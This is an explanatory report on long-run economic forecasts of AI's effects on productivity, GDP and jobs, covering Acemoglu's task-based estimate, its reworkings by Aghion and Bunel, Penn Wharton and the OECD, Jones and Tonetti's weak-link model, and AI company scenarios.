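# Long-run economic forecasts for advanced AI, and why AI companies' own projections matter for policy

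## What a long-run forecast of AI's economic effects contains

A long-run forecast of AI's economic effects estimates how AI will change a country's output, wages and employment over five years to several decades. Most current estimates concern generative AI, the kind of program that writes text and computer code on request. Economists at universities, central banks and investment banks have produced such estimates, and recently AI companies have too. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic, notes that estimates of the effect on productivity span orders of magnitude and that forecast effects on employment range from negligible to catastrophic.

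Governments want long-run forecasts because they make commitments that last for decades. Someone who joins a pension scheme at 25 may still draw on it at 90. A treasury that sells a thirty-year bond in 2026 has to repay it in 2056, out of tax revenue it can only estimate now. Payroll taxes rise and fall with wages, and a training programme that takes years to set up and complete depends on a guess about which jobs will exist in the 2030s. Every long-term budget therefore contains an assumption about AI, even if it is only that AI changes nothing. The speed of the change matters as well as its size. In *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal point out that a transformation over three years and one over twenty pose different policy problems, because the fast one could displace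 many workers at once while the slow one leaves time to adapt.

### Forecasts, scenarios and exposure estimates

A forecast states what its author expects to happen, ideally with a probability. A scenario describes what would follow from stated assumptions. It carries no probability, so an economist can publish one and think it unlikely. An exposure estimate gives only the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. If half of a bookkeeper's tasks are exposed, the bookkeeper may lose the job, do the same job in less time, or see no change because the employer never bought the software. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, AI may take over many tasks within jobs without eliminating the jobs.

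Journalists often report scenarios as forecasts. In February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published an essay written as a market report from June 2028. In it, AI has replaced large numbers of office workers, unemployment is 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 percent from its peak. The essay carried the label "scenario, not a prediction", according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*, but Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) ran under the headline "S&P 500 to drop 38% from 2026 highs by June 2028". US share prices fell on the Monday after the essay appeared, with the Dow Jones index down 1.7 percent. Trade worries and new AI products were also weighing on the market, so it is hard to know how much of the fall the essay caused. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore*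 (2026) raised the possibility that this was the first such dip to owe something to "a self-published work of fiction".

Some headlines about Anthropic's paper in September 2026 could mislead readers in a similar way. Korinek and colleagues set out three scenarios for the US economy up to 2030 and write that these "are not predictions", but The News International titled its article *Anthropic’s new model predicts how AI could reshape the US economy* (2026). Euronews' headline, *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026), accurately describes the most extreme scenario but omits the others, including one in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Brown (2026) did better in *How AI might reshape the economy*, a report for the news site Axios, by telling readers at the outset that there were three scenarios.

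### What the forecasts measure

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and economic growth is its yearly percentage change after inflation. Because growth compounds, small differences in the rate become large differences in output over decades. An economy that grows at 2.5 percent a year instead of 2 is 16 percent larger after thirty years. Output doubles in 35 years at 2 percent growth and in about 5 years at 15 percent. Growth also affects the burden of government debt. If a government owes one year's GDP, pays the interest and borrows nothing more, then, leaving inflation aside, thirty years of growth at 2 percent would shrink its debt to 55 percent of GDP, and growth at 2.5 percent would shrink it to 48 percent.

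Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output per unit of labour and capital combined. A bakery raises its TFP if it gets more bread out of the same oven and the same baker, but not if it adds a second oven and a second baker and sells twice as much bread. Better technology also encourages firms to invest, which makes GDP rise by more than TFP, so anyone comparing two forecasts has to check which measure each one uses. In Anthropic's middle scenario, AI raises TFP by 3.1 percent and GDP by 8.3 percent by 2030.

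The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, about 60 percent in the United States today. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of buildings, machines, software and other capital. The labour share can fall while the economy grows. If output rose by a third while the labour share fell from 60 to 45 percent, workers as a group would earn the same as before, and all the extra income would go to owners of capital. A finance ministry that relies on payroll taxes would then collect no extra revenue unless it changed what it taxes.

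Economists state all these effects relative to a no-AI path, the course they assume the economy would take without AI. "GDP 8 percent higher in 2030" means 8 percent above that path, which already includes the growth they expect without AI. Similarly, a wage can fall below its no-AI path and still be higher than it is today.

### The inputs

Most of the models behind these numbers are task-based. A task-based model treats the economy as a long list of tasks (reviewing a contract, taking a patient's history, laying a pipe), each of which either workers or capital can do. Firms give each task to whichever is cheaper. AI enters as a form of capital that becomes able to do more tasks, or as a tool that makes workers faster at the tasks they keep. To get from there to a number for 2030 or 2050, an economist has to supply six things:

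- What AI can do. This is the share of the economy's tasks that AI could perform or speed up, with each task counted by how much money goes into it.
- How widely people use it, which economists call diffusion. An AI system that can review contracts affects output only in the reviews where somebody uses it.
- The gain per task: how much cheaper or faster the work gets.
- Whether AI automates or augments. Automation means that AI does the task in place of a worker, and augmentation means that the worker does it faster. The two can raise output by similar amounts and have very different effects on pay.
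- How fast firms can build capital. Korinek and colleagues explain that where new machines are easy to add, the gains eventually reach workers as higher wages. While capital is scarce, its owners keep more of them.
- Whether research itself speeds up. If AI helps researchers, and their discoveries improve AI, which then helps researchers further, the economy has a research feedback loop, and growth may accelerate.

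A model that includes unemployment must also account for how hard it is for a displaced worker to find a different kind of job, since a software engineer, for example, needs time to retrain as an electrician.

There is a large gap between what AI can do and what firms use it for. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note from the US Federal Reserve, discuss a well-known measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a human expert would need. That length has been doubling every several months. But this measures technical feasibility, and a firm also has to pay to fit the model into its own systems and then pay for each use. The cost of fitting it in is often high, and no statistician observes it directly.

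For modest changes, the gain in TFP is roughly the product of four inputs: the share of GDP in exposed tasks, the fraction of those tasks that firms can profitably automate, the cost saving on each, and an adjusted labour share. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two well-known uses of this formula. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, arrives at a gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel arrive at 6.8 percent. Aghion and Bunel's figure for exposed tasks is 3 times Acemoglu's, their figure for profitable automation 2.2 times, their cost saving 1.5 times and their labour share 1.07 times. Each difference might pass for a matter of judgement, but together they multiply to about ten, enough to turn a barely visible effect into a substantial one.

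For larger changes, the outcome also depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task or input can make up for less of another. Suppose a restaurant spends half its money on cooking and half on serving, then buys equipment that lets the kitchen turn out ten times as many dishes while the waiters work as before. With an elasticity of 0.5, the value that Korinek and colleagues assume across tasks, the restaurant's output rises only 1.8 times (1 divided by the sum of 0.5/10 and 0.5/1), and even an infinitely fast kitchen could only double it. If diners can collect their own food from a counter, cooking can partly stand in for serving. With an elasticity of 2, the same equipment raises output 4.3 times, and faster cooking could keep raising it without limit. Output has a ceiling only when the elasticity is below one, because the scarce input then holds it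 back.

Published estimates fall on both sides of that line. In the first version of the restaurant, serving is what economists call a weak link, a task that is hard to automate and that limits total output however productive the other tasks become. Much of the disagreement about the long run concerns how many weak links exist and how long they will last. Models that assume AI will eventually remove nearly all of them, including those in research, can produce explosive growth, often defined as output rising by 30 percent a year or more, which is many times the historical rate.

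### The record up to late 2026

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), is the fullest official review of the evidence so far. They published it on 12 November 2026 but did most of the analysis in June. They find that investment has surged and adoption has been rapid. The effects on jobs and productivity have been small so far, and those on jobs are somewhat mixed.

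According to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), the capital spending of five companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) passed $400 billion in 2025, more than four times the roughly $97 billion they spent in 2020, and projections for 2026 are above $800 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, estimates that the planned US expansion would average 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the country's canal, railway, electrification or highway booms took at the time. The Federal Reserve economists project that data-centre investment will exceed 2 percent of GDP by the end of 2027, according to *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a summary of their paper by the Chinese financial site 金融界.

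About half of this spending goes on imports, which add nothing to domestic output. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, ran the buildout through the Federal Reserve's main economic model and found that by itself it had raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent together with the accompanying stock market boom. An older and much more quoted estimate, which the Richmond Fed repeats, is that AI investment accounted for nearly 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. That estimate is a share of six months' growth, while Furman compares the whole economy with one in which the buildout never happened, which is closer to what a forecaster needs. Neither number has much to do with AI making people more productive, though Furman sees small and debatable signs of that "if you squint".

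More than 40 percent of US workers use AI at work, but only about 10 percent use it every day, according to 金融界's account of the Federal Reserve paper. Among firms, the adoption rate is about 20 percent in the Census Bureau's survey and between 58 and 78 percent in others, depending on how the question is worded and whether large firms are given more weight. Use tends to be shallow in any case. American executives surveyed for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reported larger productivity gains than the researchers could measure.

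In experiments on single tasks, the gains are often large. The SIEPR brief cites a call centre where an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 percent, and by 30 percent among novices, and a trial in which programmers finished a coding task 56 percent faster. Soto and colleagues did not find similar gains across whole industries. Productivity has grown faster in the industries most exposed to AI, but this was already true earlier. They suggest that speeding up one task does little for a firm whose bottleneck is elsewhere. The gains are also hard to measure. The US national accounts have no line for AI, and *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, a paper from the agency that compiles those accounts, reports evidence of productivity gains that becomes less robust under a different assumption about when AI became widespread.

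The evidence on jobs is the most disputed. According to the SIEPR brief, the unemployment rate has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth, the opposite of what one would expect if exposure led to job losses. Young workers may be an exception. The Federal Reserve economists cite a study in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations fell 16 percent relative to older colleagues and to less exposed work, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Part of that decline may have other causes. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and two studies find that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall between those two events. When Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who did the best-known work on young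 workers, controlled for such influences, the drop became notable only from 2024. AI models had improved considerably by then and were more widely used, so AI is a more plausible cause of the later decline than of the earlier one.

Other reviewers are more sceptical. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* concludes that claims of harm to particular groups are premature. A Yale Budget Lab analysis of 14 October 2026 found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

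### Why this record fits both small and very large effects

All this supports the low forecasts, but only weakly, because the high forecasts imply nearly the same record for these years. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percent to GDP in its first year. On one path the effect grows by another 0.1 points every year, and on another it doubles every year. In the third year the effects are 0.3 and 0.4 percent, a difference too small to distinguish from ordinary revisions to GDP statistics. In the tenth year they are 1 percent and 51 percent. Korinek and colleagues find the same pattern in their scenarios, which hardly diverge before 2028. They conclude that today's muted labour market data are consistent with both the mildest scenario and the start of something more extreme.

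The historical evidence is also inconclusive. Firms bought personal computers throughout the 1980s, but the economic return became measurable only in the late 1990s, after firms had also paid for new software, retraining and reorganisation. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) recalled the economic historian Paul David's description of the factory built around the electric dynamo as "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". Such delays explain why a powerful technology can have little visible effect at first, but someone could also cite them for twenty years to defend a technology that is simply disappointing.

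It would help to know in advance which observations should change a forecaster's mind. Soto and colleagues describe the US economy in mid-2026 as being in a "buildout phase" and name three such observations: a lasting change in hiring, layoffs or unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI; productivity gains that accompany the capital spending; and a widening gap in productivity growth between the industries most and least exposed to AI. They warn that the gap needs careful interpretation, since those industries may already have been on different trends.

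## Acemoglu's estimate of small gains over ten years

Daron Acemoglu, who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, produced the best-known of the low forecasts. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would raise US total factor productivity by a total of no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, and GDP by 0.9 to 1.6 percent. Goldman Sachs had forecast an extra 1.5 percent of productivity growth every year. Acemoglu's formula has four inputs and is easy to check, and several economists have redone the calculation with their own inputs. Anthropic's economists use the same formula in their scenarios.

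Readers may also see a figure of 0.71 percent from the April 2024 draft, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The journal *Economic Policy* published the final version in its 2025 volume.

### Hulten's theorem

The formula goes back to a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, which links savings on single tasks to the productivity of the whole economy:

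TFP gain ≈ the sum, over all tasks, of (the task's share of GDP × the cost saving on that task)

Suppose bookkeeping accounts for 5 percent of GDP and new software makes it 20 percent cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output with 1 percent fewer resources (5 percent times 20 percent), so TFP rises by about 1 percent.

Some bookkeepers would move to other work and many prices would shift, but the theorem lets an economist ignore these adjustments. In a competitive economy, firms have already put workers and machines roughly where they are worth most, so moving a few of them adds almost nothing to output. A dollar saved also counts the same whether it comes from automation or augmentation. The theorem requires competitive markets, constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output) and small changes, and the last condition may not hold for AI.

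### The calculation

Acemoglu estimates that 20 percent of tasks are exposed to AI. He used grades from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had the AI model GPT-4 grade the 19,265 tasks in O*NET, a US catalogue of occupations, by how much of each task AI could do. The grades assume 2023 language models plus software that developers might build on them. Acemoglu counted only tasks graded above one half and weighted them by the wages US employers paid between 2019 and 2022.

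**Acemoglu estimates that 23 percent of exposed tasks will be worth handing to AI within ten years.** The figure comes from a 2024 study by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, who compared the cost of an AI system with the wages it would save. They studied only computer vision, software that interprets images. Acemoglu had no other source, so he applied their figure to the other exposed tasks as well, which he concedes is "not an innocuous step". Together the two inputs give 4.6 percent of GDP.

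Acemoglu put the **saving on labour costs** at 27 percent, the average of two experiments published in 2023. In one, office workers using ChatGPT-3.5 finished short writing jobs 40 percent faster. In the other, the 2023 version of the call-centre study, customer service staff worked 14 percent faster. He left out the programming trial, where the gain was 56 percent, because the task was narrow and the tool's developers had trained it on very similar material.

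Exposed tasks also need computers and office space, which AI does not make cheaper. Using national accounts for 2018 to 2022, Acemoglu put labour at 53.5 percent of the cost of these tasks, so a 27 percent saving on labour reduces the total cost by 14.4 percent. The draft had used 57 percent, which is why its total was higher.

Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a gain of 0.66 percent over the decade, which adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth.

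Acemoglu then lowers the figure, arguing that researchers have tested AI mostly on easy tasks. He calls a task easy to learn if success is observable and depends on the action in a simple way, as with boiling an egg. Diagnosing a persistent cough is hard because there is no large set of correct diagnoses to train on, so an AI system has to imitate doctors and will tend to perform about as well as the average one. Acemoglu classes 73 percent of exposed tasks as easy and assumes a labour saving of 7 percent on the rest, half the saving in the customer service experiment. With these assumptions, TFP rises by 0.53 percent. The 7 percent is a guess, and he describes the assumptions as speculative.

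Acemoglu converts the TFP gain into a GDP gain by adding the effect of extra investment. If the capital stock grows in step with output, the GDP gain equals the TFP gain divided by one minus the capital share. With a capital share of 0.43, the multiplier is 1.75, so GDP rises by 1.16 percent, or by 0.93 percent with the lower TFP figure. A larger investment boom would put GDP 1.4 to 1.56 percent above the no-AI path. Acemoglu notes that this extra investment would not make households better off, since it comes out of their potential consumption. In the same calculation, average wages rise by about 1 percent or slightly less, and the capital share rises by 0.31 percentage points.

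### The same formula with other inputs

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) substantially raised three of Acemoglu's inputs and got an estimate ten times higher, at 0.68 percentage points a year.

Aghion and Bunel used 60 percent for exposure, from a study that rates the abilities an occupation requires instead of its tasks. That study does not weight its figure by GDP, and they assume that weighting would change little. They used 50 percent for profitability. Svanberg's 23 percent holds at the costs of the time, but her team also estimated how the share would grow as AI got cheaper. Aghion and Bunel assumed that costs fall by 22 percent a year, the recent rate for computing power. Acemoglu objects that computing is only part of the cost of an AI system, and that programming and data will not get cheaper at the same pace. His objection to the rate is reasonable, but he assumes no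 fall in cost at all over ten years in his own baseline, which is harder to defend. Aghion and Bunel used 40 percent for the labour saving. They included the programmers and counted customer service at about 25 percent, the level they read from the months after staff had got used to the tool.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, changed less of Acemoglu's calculation. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, kept the 23 percent and started from a labour saving of 25 percent, but put exposure at 40 percent, using the same task grades as Acemoglu. Those grades, from Eloundou and colleagues, sort tasks into five bands by how much of the task AI can do, with a score assigned to each for convenience: none (0), up to half (0.25), 50 to 90 percent (0.5), 90 to 99 percent (0.75) and all (1). According to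 Arnon, Acemoglu read the scores as percentages, so he took 0.5 to mean half the task and dropped the whole 50 to 90 percent band. If Arnon is right, this misreading explains why Acemoglu put exposure at 20 percent rather than 40, and it halved his result.

Arnon also added a timetable for adoption, based on earlier technologies such as personal computers and the internet, and assumed the labour saving would grow to 40 percent over the coming decades. In the Penn Wharton projection, TFP and GDP are 1.5 percent higher than they would be without AI by 2035, nearly 3 percent higher by 2055 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075. The boost to annual growth peaks at about 0.2 percentage points in the early 2030s, then fades almost entirely because firms run out of tasks to convert to AI.

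The table starts from Acemoglu's published inputs and changes one at a time.

| Input changed | From | To | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.66% |
| Tasks exposed | 20% | 40% (Arnon) | 1.3% |
| Tasks exposed | 20% | 60% (Aghion and Bunel) | 2.0% |
| Profitable share | 23% | 50% (Aghion and Bunel) | 1.4% |
| Profitable share | 23% | 80% (Aghion and Bunel's upper limit) | 2.3% |
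| Labour saving | 27% | 36% (Acemoglu's own check, with the programmers) | 0.89% |
| Labour saving | 27% | 40% (Aghion and Bunel) | 0.98% |
| Labour's share of cost | 0.535 | 0.57 (Acemoglu's draft) | 0.71% |
| All four | – | Aghion and Bunel's main case | 6.8% |

No single change takes the gain above 2.3 percent.

Economists at the OECD estimated the gain sector by sector. Their first paper, *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), put it at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year, roughly four to nine times Acemoglu's estimate. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues extended the work to other countries in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (2025). They projected the share of firms that will use AI in their core business by 2034, rather than the share of tasks worth automating. About 30 percent of American firms will use AI this way if it spreads as slowly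 as electricity did, and about 60 percent will if it spreads as fast as mobile phones did. They also treated a task-level gain of 30 percent as a saving on all costs, whereas Acemoglu counts only labour costs, and this choice alone nearly doubles the result.

They estimate that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 in Italy and Japan. Finance, software and professional services, where AI can help with 50 to 80 percent of tasks, make up about a quarter of the American economy and about 15 percent of the Japanese and Italian ones. At the top of the range, the American gain would be about as large as the one from computers and the internet in the 1990s.

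The OECD and Penn Wharton economists differ on how the exposed sectors' share of the economy changes as those sectors become more productive. In Arnon's projection the share rises, which lifts growth slightly but permanently. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, allow for the share to shrink, which is known as the Baumol effect. As software and legal advice get cheaper, people may spend less of their income on them and more on care or construction, where productivity grows slowly. Even so, they find that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the United States.

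### Where the formula stops working

Hulten's formula is a first-order approximation, so it gets less accurate as the changes get larger. When the restaurant's kitchen becomes ten times faster, the cost of cooking a dish falls by 90 percent, and since cooking is half of the restaurant's spending, the formula gives a gain of 45 percent. If we instead measure the same change as a 900 percent rise in the kitchen's productivity, the formula gives 450 percent. The actual gain is about 80 or 330 percent, depending on the elasticity of substitution. The formula includes neither this elasticity nor weak links.

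Whether the effect of AI is entered as a cost saving or a productivity increase matters little for changes as small as Acemoglu's. Converting his 14.4 percent saving to a productivity increase gives a TFP gain of 0.77 percent instead of 0.66. The choice matters a great deal for *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), an experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers in which each year of progress in AI models cut the time per task by 8 percent. Extended over ten years, that trend becomes a productivity effect of 175 percent. Multiplying this by exposure of 19.9 percent and a labour share of 57 percent gives a TFP gain of about 20 percent. However, work that goes 2.75 times as fast costs 64 percent less, and using that saving instead gives a gain of 7 percent. The calculation also leaves out which tasks are worth automating. Including Svanberg's 23 percent reduces the gain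 to 1.7 percent.

All these estimates also leave out potentially larger gains from new products and faster science, because the formula counts only savings on existing tasks. Acemoglu's model allows for new tasks, and he agrees that they could matter more than the savings he counts. He leaves them out of the estimate because, he says, they are hard to measure and the industry is working mainly on automation and on making money from personal data. Some new tasks would also do harm. In an illustration based on a study of social media, manipulative products and spending on cyberattacks and defences add 2 percent to GDP while making people 0.72 percent worse off. He dismisses faster science in one sentence as unlikely to have large effects within ten years.

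*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the paper claims to cover AI's whole macroeconomic impact but leaves out the most important channels. Acemoglu does state what he omits, including the possibility that AI transforms the entire economy. His estimate therefore covers cost savings on today's tasks, and readers who take it as a forecast of everything AI will do are assuming something about science that he did not calculate. Aghion and Bunel also leave out the production of ideas, and say their estimate may be a lower bound for that reason.

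The experiments used AI systems that are now several generations old, but this has a limited effect on the estimate. In the supplemental appendix by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, seven studies show an average productivity gain of 37 percent. Using that figure in place of 27 percent raises Acemoglu's total to 0.91 percent. Even if AI did the affected tasks with no labour cost, the total would be only 2.5 percent, because those tasks make up 4.6 percent of GDP. The age of the other two inputs matters more, because whether AI can do a task and whether it is worth paying for depend on the systems' capabilities and price, which have both changed a lot since 2023.

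### Acemoglu's position in 2026

Acemoglu had not changed his estimate as of June. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, an interview for Fortune (Lichtenberg, 2026), gives it as a TFP gain of about 0.55 percent over ten years, with about 5 percent of tasks profitably automated and GDP up by 1 to 1.5 percent. These are his published numbers, lightly rounded, so he appears to have reaffirmed the estimate without recalculating it from newer data.

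Acemoglu defends his estimate by arguing that the evidence still comes from well-defined tasks, which are not typical of the economy. He thinks current models fail where work depends on judgement and context, and that for very large gains from automation "we really, really need something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across most kinds of work). He doubts that such a system is near. In October, he wrote in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (collected by Gans, 2026) that current models have "impressive capabilities" but may be a distorted form of intelligence.

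He also expects adoption to be slow. In a July 2026 essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, he recalls that the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was 95 percent accurate in 1997, yet consumers got almost nothing from the technology for two decades because of takeovers, poor marketing choices and incompatible software. He predicts that AI will be able to replace people fully in less than 5 percent of work over the next ten years. The 4.6 percent in his paper also includes tasks where AI only makes the worker faster. In the paper he called his estimate an upper bound partly because fewer than 1.5 percent of American businesses had invested in AI in 2019. That argument for slow adoption is weaker now, since even the Census Bureau's cautious survey put the share using AI at about 20 percent by 2026.

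Productivity statistics cannot yet show whether AI's gains will be small. Luck reports in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that US TFP grew by only 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026, after an adjustment for firms working their existing staff and equipment harder. Labour productivity grew by about 2.5 percent over the same period. The TFP figure reflects every influence on productivity, so AI may have raised it while other factors lowered it. The figure is also compatible with Arnon's much higher long-run forecast, in which AI adds just 0.01 percentage points to growth in 2025 and 0.18 in 2030.

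## Jones and Tonetti on slow tasks that hold back growth

Acemoglu's formula leaves out weak links, the slow tasks that hold back the rest of the economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026) model these tasks in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Both are economists at Stanford's business school, and Charles Jones also worked on Anthropic's scenario paper. They estimate how much automation has contributed to US growth since 1950, then use the model to project future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern, income per person in 2040 is only 3 percent above its current trend. If machines across the whole economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, income per person is 2.4 times the trend. These figures come from the draft of 29 March 2026, which carries a warning that the numbers may change.

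### How the model works

Output in the model combines a large number of tasks:

Y = Z × (sum over all tasks of αᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Yᵢ is how much of task i gets done, αᵢ is the task's importance, σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and Z covers other influences on productivity, such as better quality. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. When σ is below one, both exponents are negative, so the tasks that get done least weigh most heavily in the sum and pull output down. A task done in unlimited quantity drops out of the sum, but the other tasks, the weak links, still limit output. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) links this idea to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger.

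Within a single task, workers and machines are perfect substitutes:

Yᵢ = (machine productivity at task i × machines) + (worker productivity at task i × workers)

As machines improve, they become the cheaper option for more and more tasks, and this switch is what Jones and Tonetti mean by automation.

Switching a task from workers to machines raises productivity only afterwards, as the machines improve. A farmer who replaces field hands with a combine harvester when the two cost the same saves nothing at first. The savings come in later years because combines keep getting better while field hands' productivity barely changes.

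### A worked example

The restaurant calculation extends to any group of tasks. Suppose AI makes them x times as productive, they previously took a share s of all spending, and other inputs stay fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, output becomes

1 / (s/x + 1 − s)

times its old level. The table shows the resulting rise in output.

| Share of spending on the improved tasks | Twice as productive | Ten times as productive | Unlimited productivity |
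|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 5% |
| 30% | 18% | 37% | 43% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% | 100% |

The share of spending that goes to tasks AI improves matters more than how well AI does each task. Doubling productivity on 30 percent of spending raises output more than three times as much as unlimited productivity on 5 percent. An AI system that goes from good to superhuman at programming therefore adds little to GDP, while one that becomes competent at nursing, building and cooking could add a great deal.

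Jones and Tonetti apply the general version of the formula, in which unlimited productivity raises output to (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)) times its old level. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP (s = 0.02), so unlimited free software would add about 2 percent to output at an elasticity (σ) of 0.5, and less than 1 percent at their preferred 0.3. If AI does all cognitive work, which they put at half of labour income, or a third of GDP, output rises by 18 percent at an elasticity of 0.3 and would more than triple at 0.75. Their slides from January used 0.5 and got 50 percent. Conversable Economist quotes a newer calculation by Jones in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19 percent, which is what the formula gives at an elasticity of 0.2.

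Jones and Tonetti call such effects small, and they are small for the result of unlimited productivity. But an 18 percent gain spread over ten years would still add about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth, far more than the roughly 0.1 points Acemoglu estimates.

The formula also keeps people and equipment in the improved tasks even after they are no longer useful there. If all of them could move to the remaining tasks and be equally productive there, the 43 percent in the table would become 104 percent. Software engineers cannot quickly become electricians, so the 43 percent figure is a better guide to the first few years than to the long run. The paper's simulations do let workers move.

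### Estimating the model from past automation

To use the model, Jones and Tonetti need to know how fast automation has proceeded, which no statistical agency measures. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each of several industries, and for private business as a whole, and to judge how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took over an average of 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

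They also assume that firms first automate the tasks that use the most labour. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

Since 1950 the productivity of labour in the model has grown by 2.3 percent a year. Automation contributes to that growth by concentrating workers on fewer tasks. This contribution equals the automation rate divided by one minus the elasticity, which is 1.7 / 0.7, or about 2.4 percent. Subtracting it leaves roughly −0.1 percent for everything else, including people getting better at the tasks they kept. But TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year, so the growth must have come from machines. Capital earned 35 percent of income on average, and dividing the unexplained growth by that share implies that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster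 than people at the tasks each performed.

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. At least 87 percent of the TFP growth up to 2023 would not have occurred. The tasks already automated would have become so cheap that people spent hardly anything on them, so further improvement would have made little difference.

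The reliability of this result depends mostly on how accurately ChatGPT reported the rate of automation. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic", and in January's draft they described it as the weak link in their results. In their robustness check, if the true automation rate is half of what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The data would then no longer show that machines improved much faster than people.

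The evidence for a low elasticity is better. Published estimates of how easily capital replaces labour mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and in this model the elasticity between tasks must be lower than that, because some of the measured substitution comes from automation itself. The history of computers also suggests a low elasticity. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. The share of US business income that goes to computers rose to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. If the elasticity were above one, the collapse in computer prices should have raised that share.

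### The projections

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to their model. In it, new ideas make machines much better and people slightly better. Producing ideas involves the same tasks as producing everything else, so automation speeds up research too.

In the version that extends past trends in private business, income per person is 3 percent above a steady 2 percent growth trend in 2040 and 13 percent above it in 2060. Annual growth reaches 2.5 percent by 2075. Jones and Tonetti run this version under three assumptions: machines eventually do every task, machines never do 3 percent of tasks, or the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

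The second version assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as they did in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, which in practice means that the equations can no longer describe growth. This simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 percent, well above the actual US rate, so its dates are better read as the number of years after such an acceleration begins.

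Jones and Tonetti trace the difference between the versions to a single number, roughly

(0.5 + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / 3

where 0.5 is the percentage by which people improve at their tasks each year and 3 is annual GDP growth, also in percent. It measures how strongly each round of progress feeds the next. Above one, growth eventually explodes. An automation rate of 1.7 percent gives about 1, and the computer industry's rate of about 4 percent gives about 2. A lower elasticity makes the number smaller, which is how weak links slow the process down.

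Many readers will have seen different figures. The January draft put output 4 percent above trend in 2040 and 19 percent above it in 2060, and had no computer-industry version. Jones's slides from May show 4 and 15 percent for the same years and add a faster scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. The projections that extend historical trends have barely changed between drafts, but the fast one depends heavily on the details.

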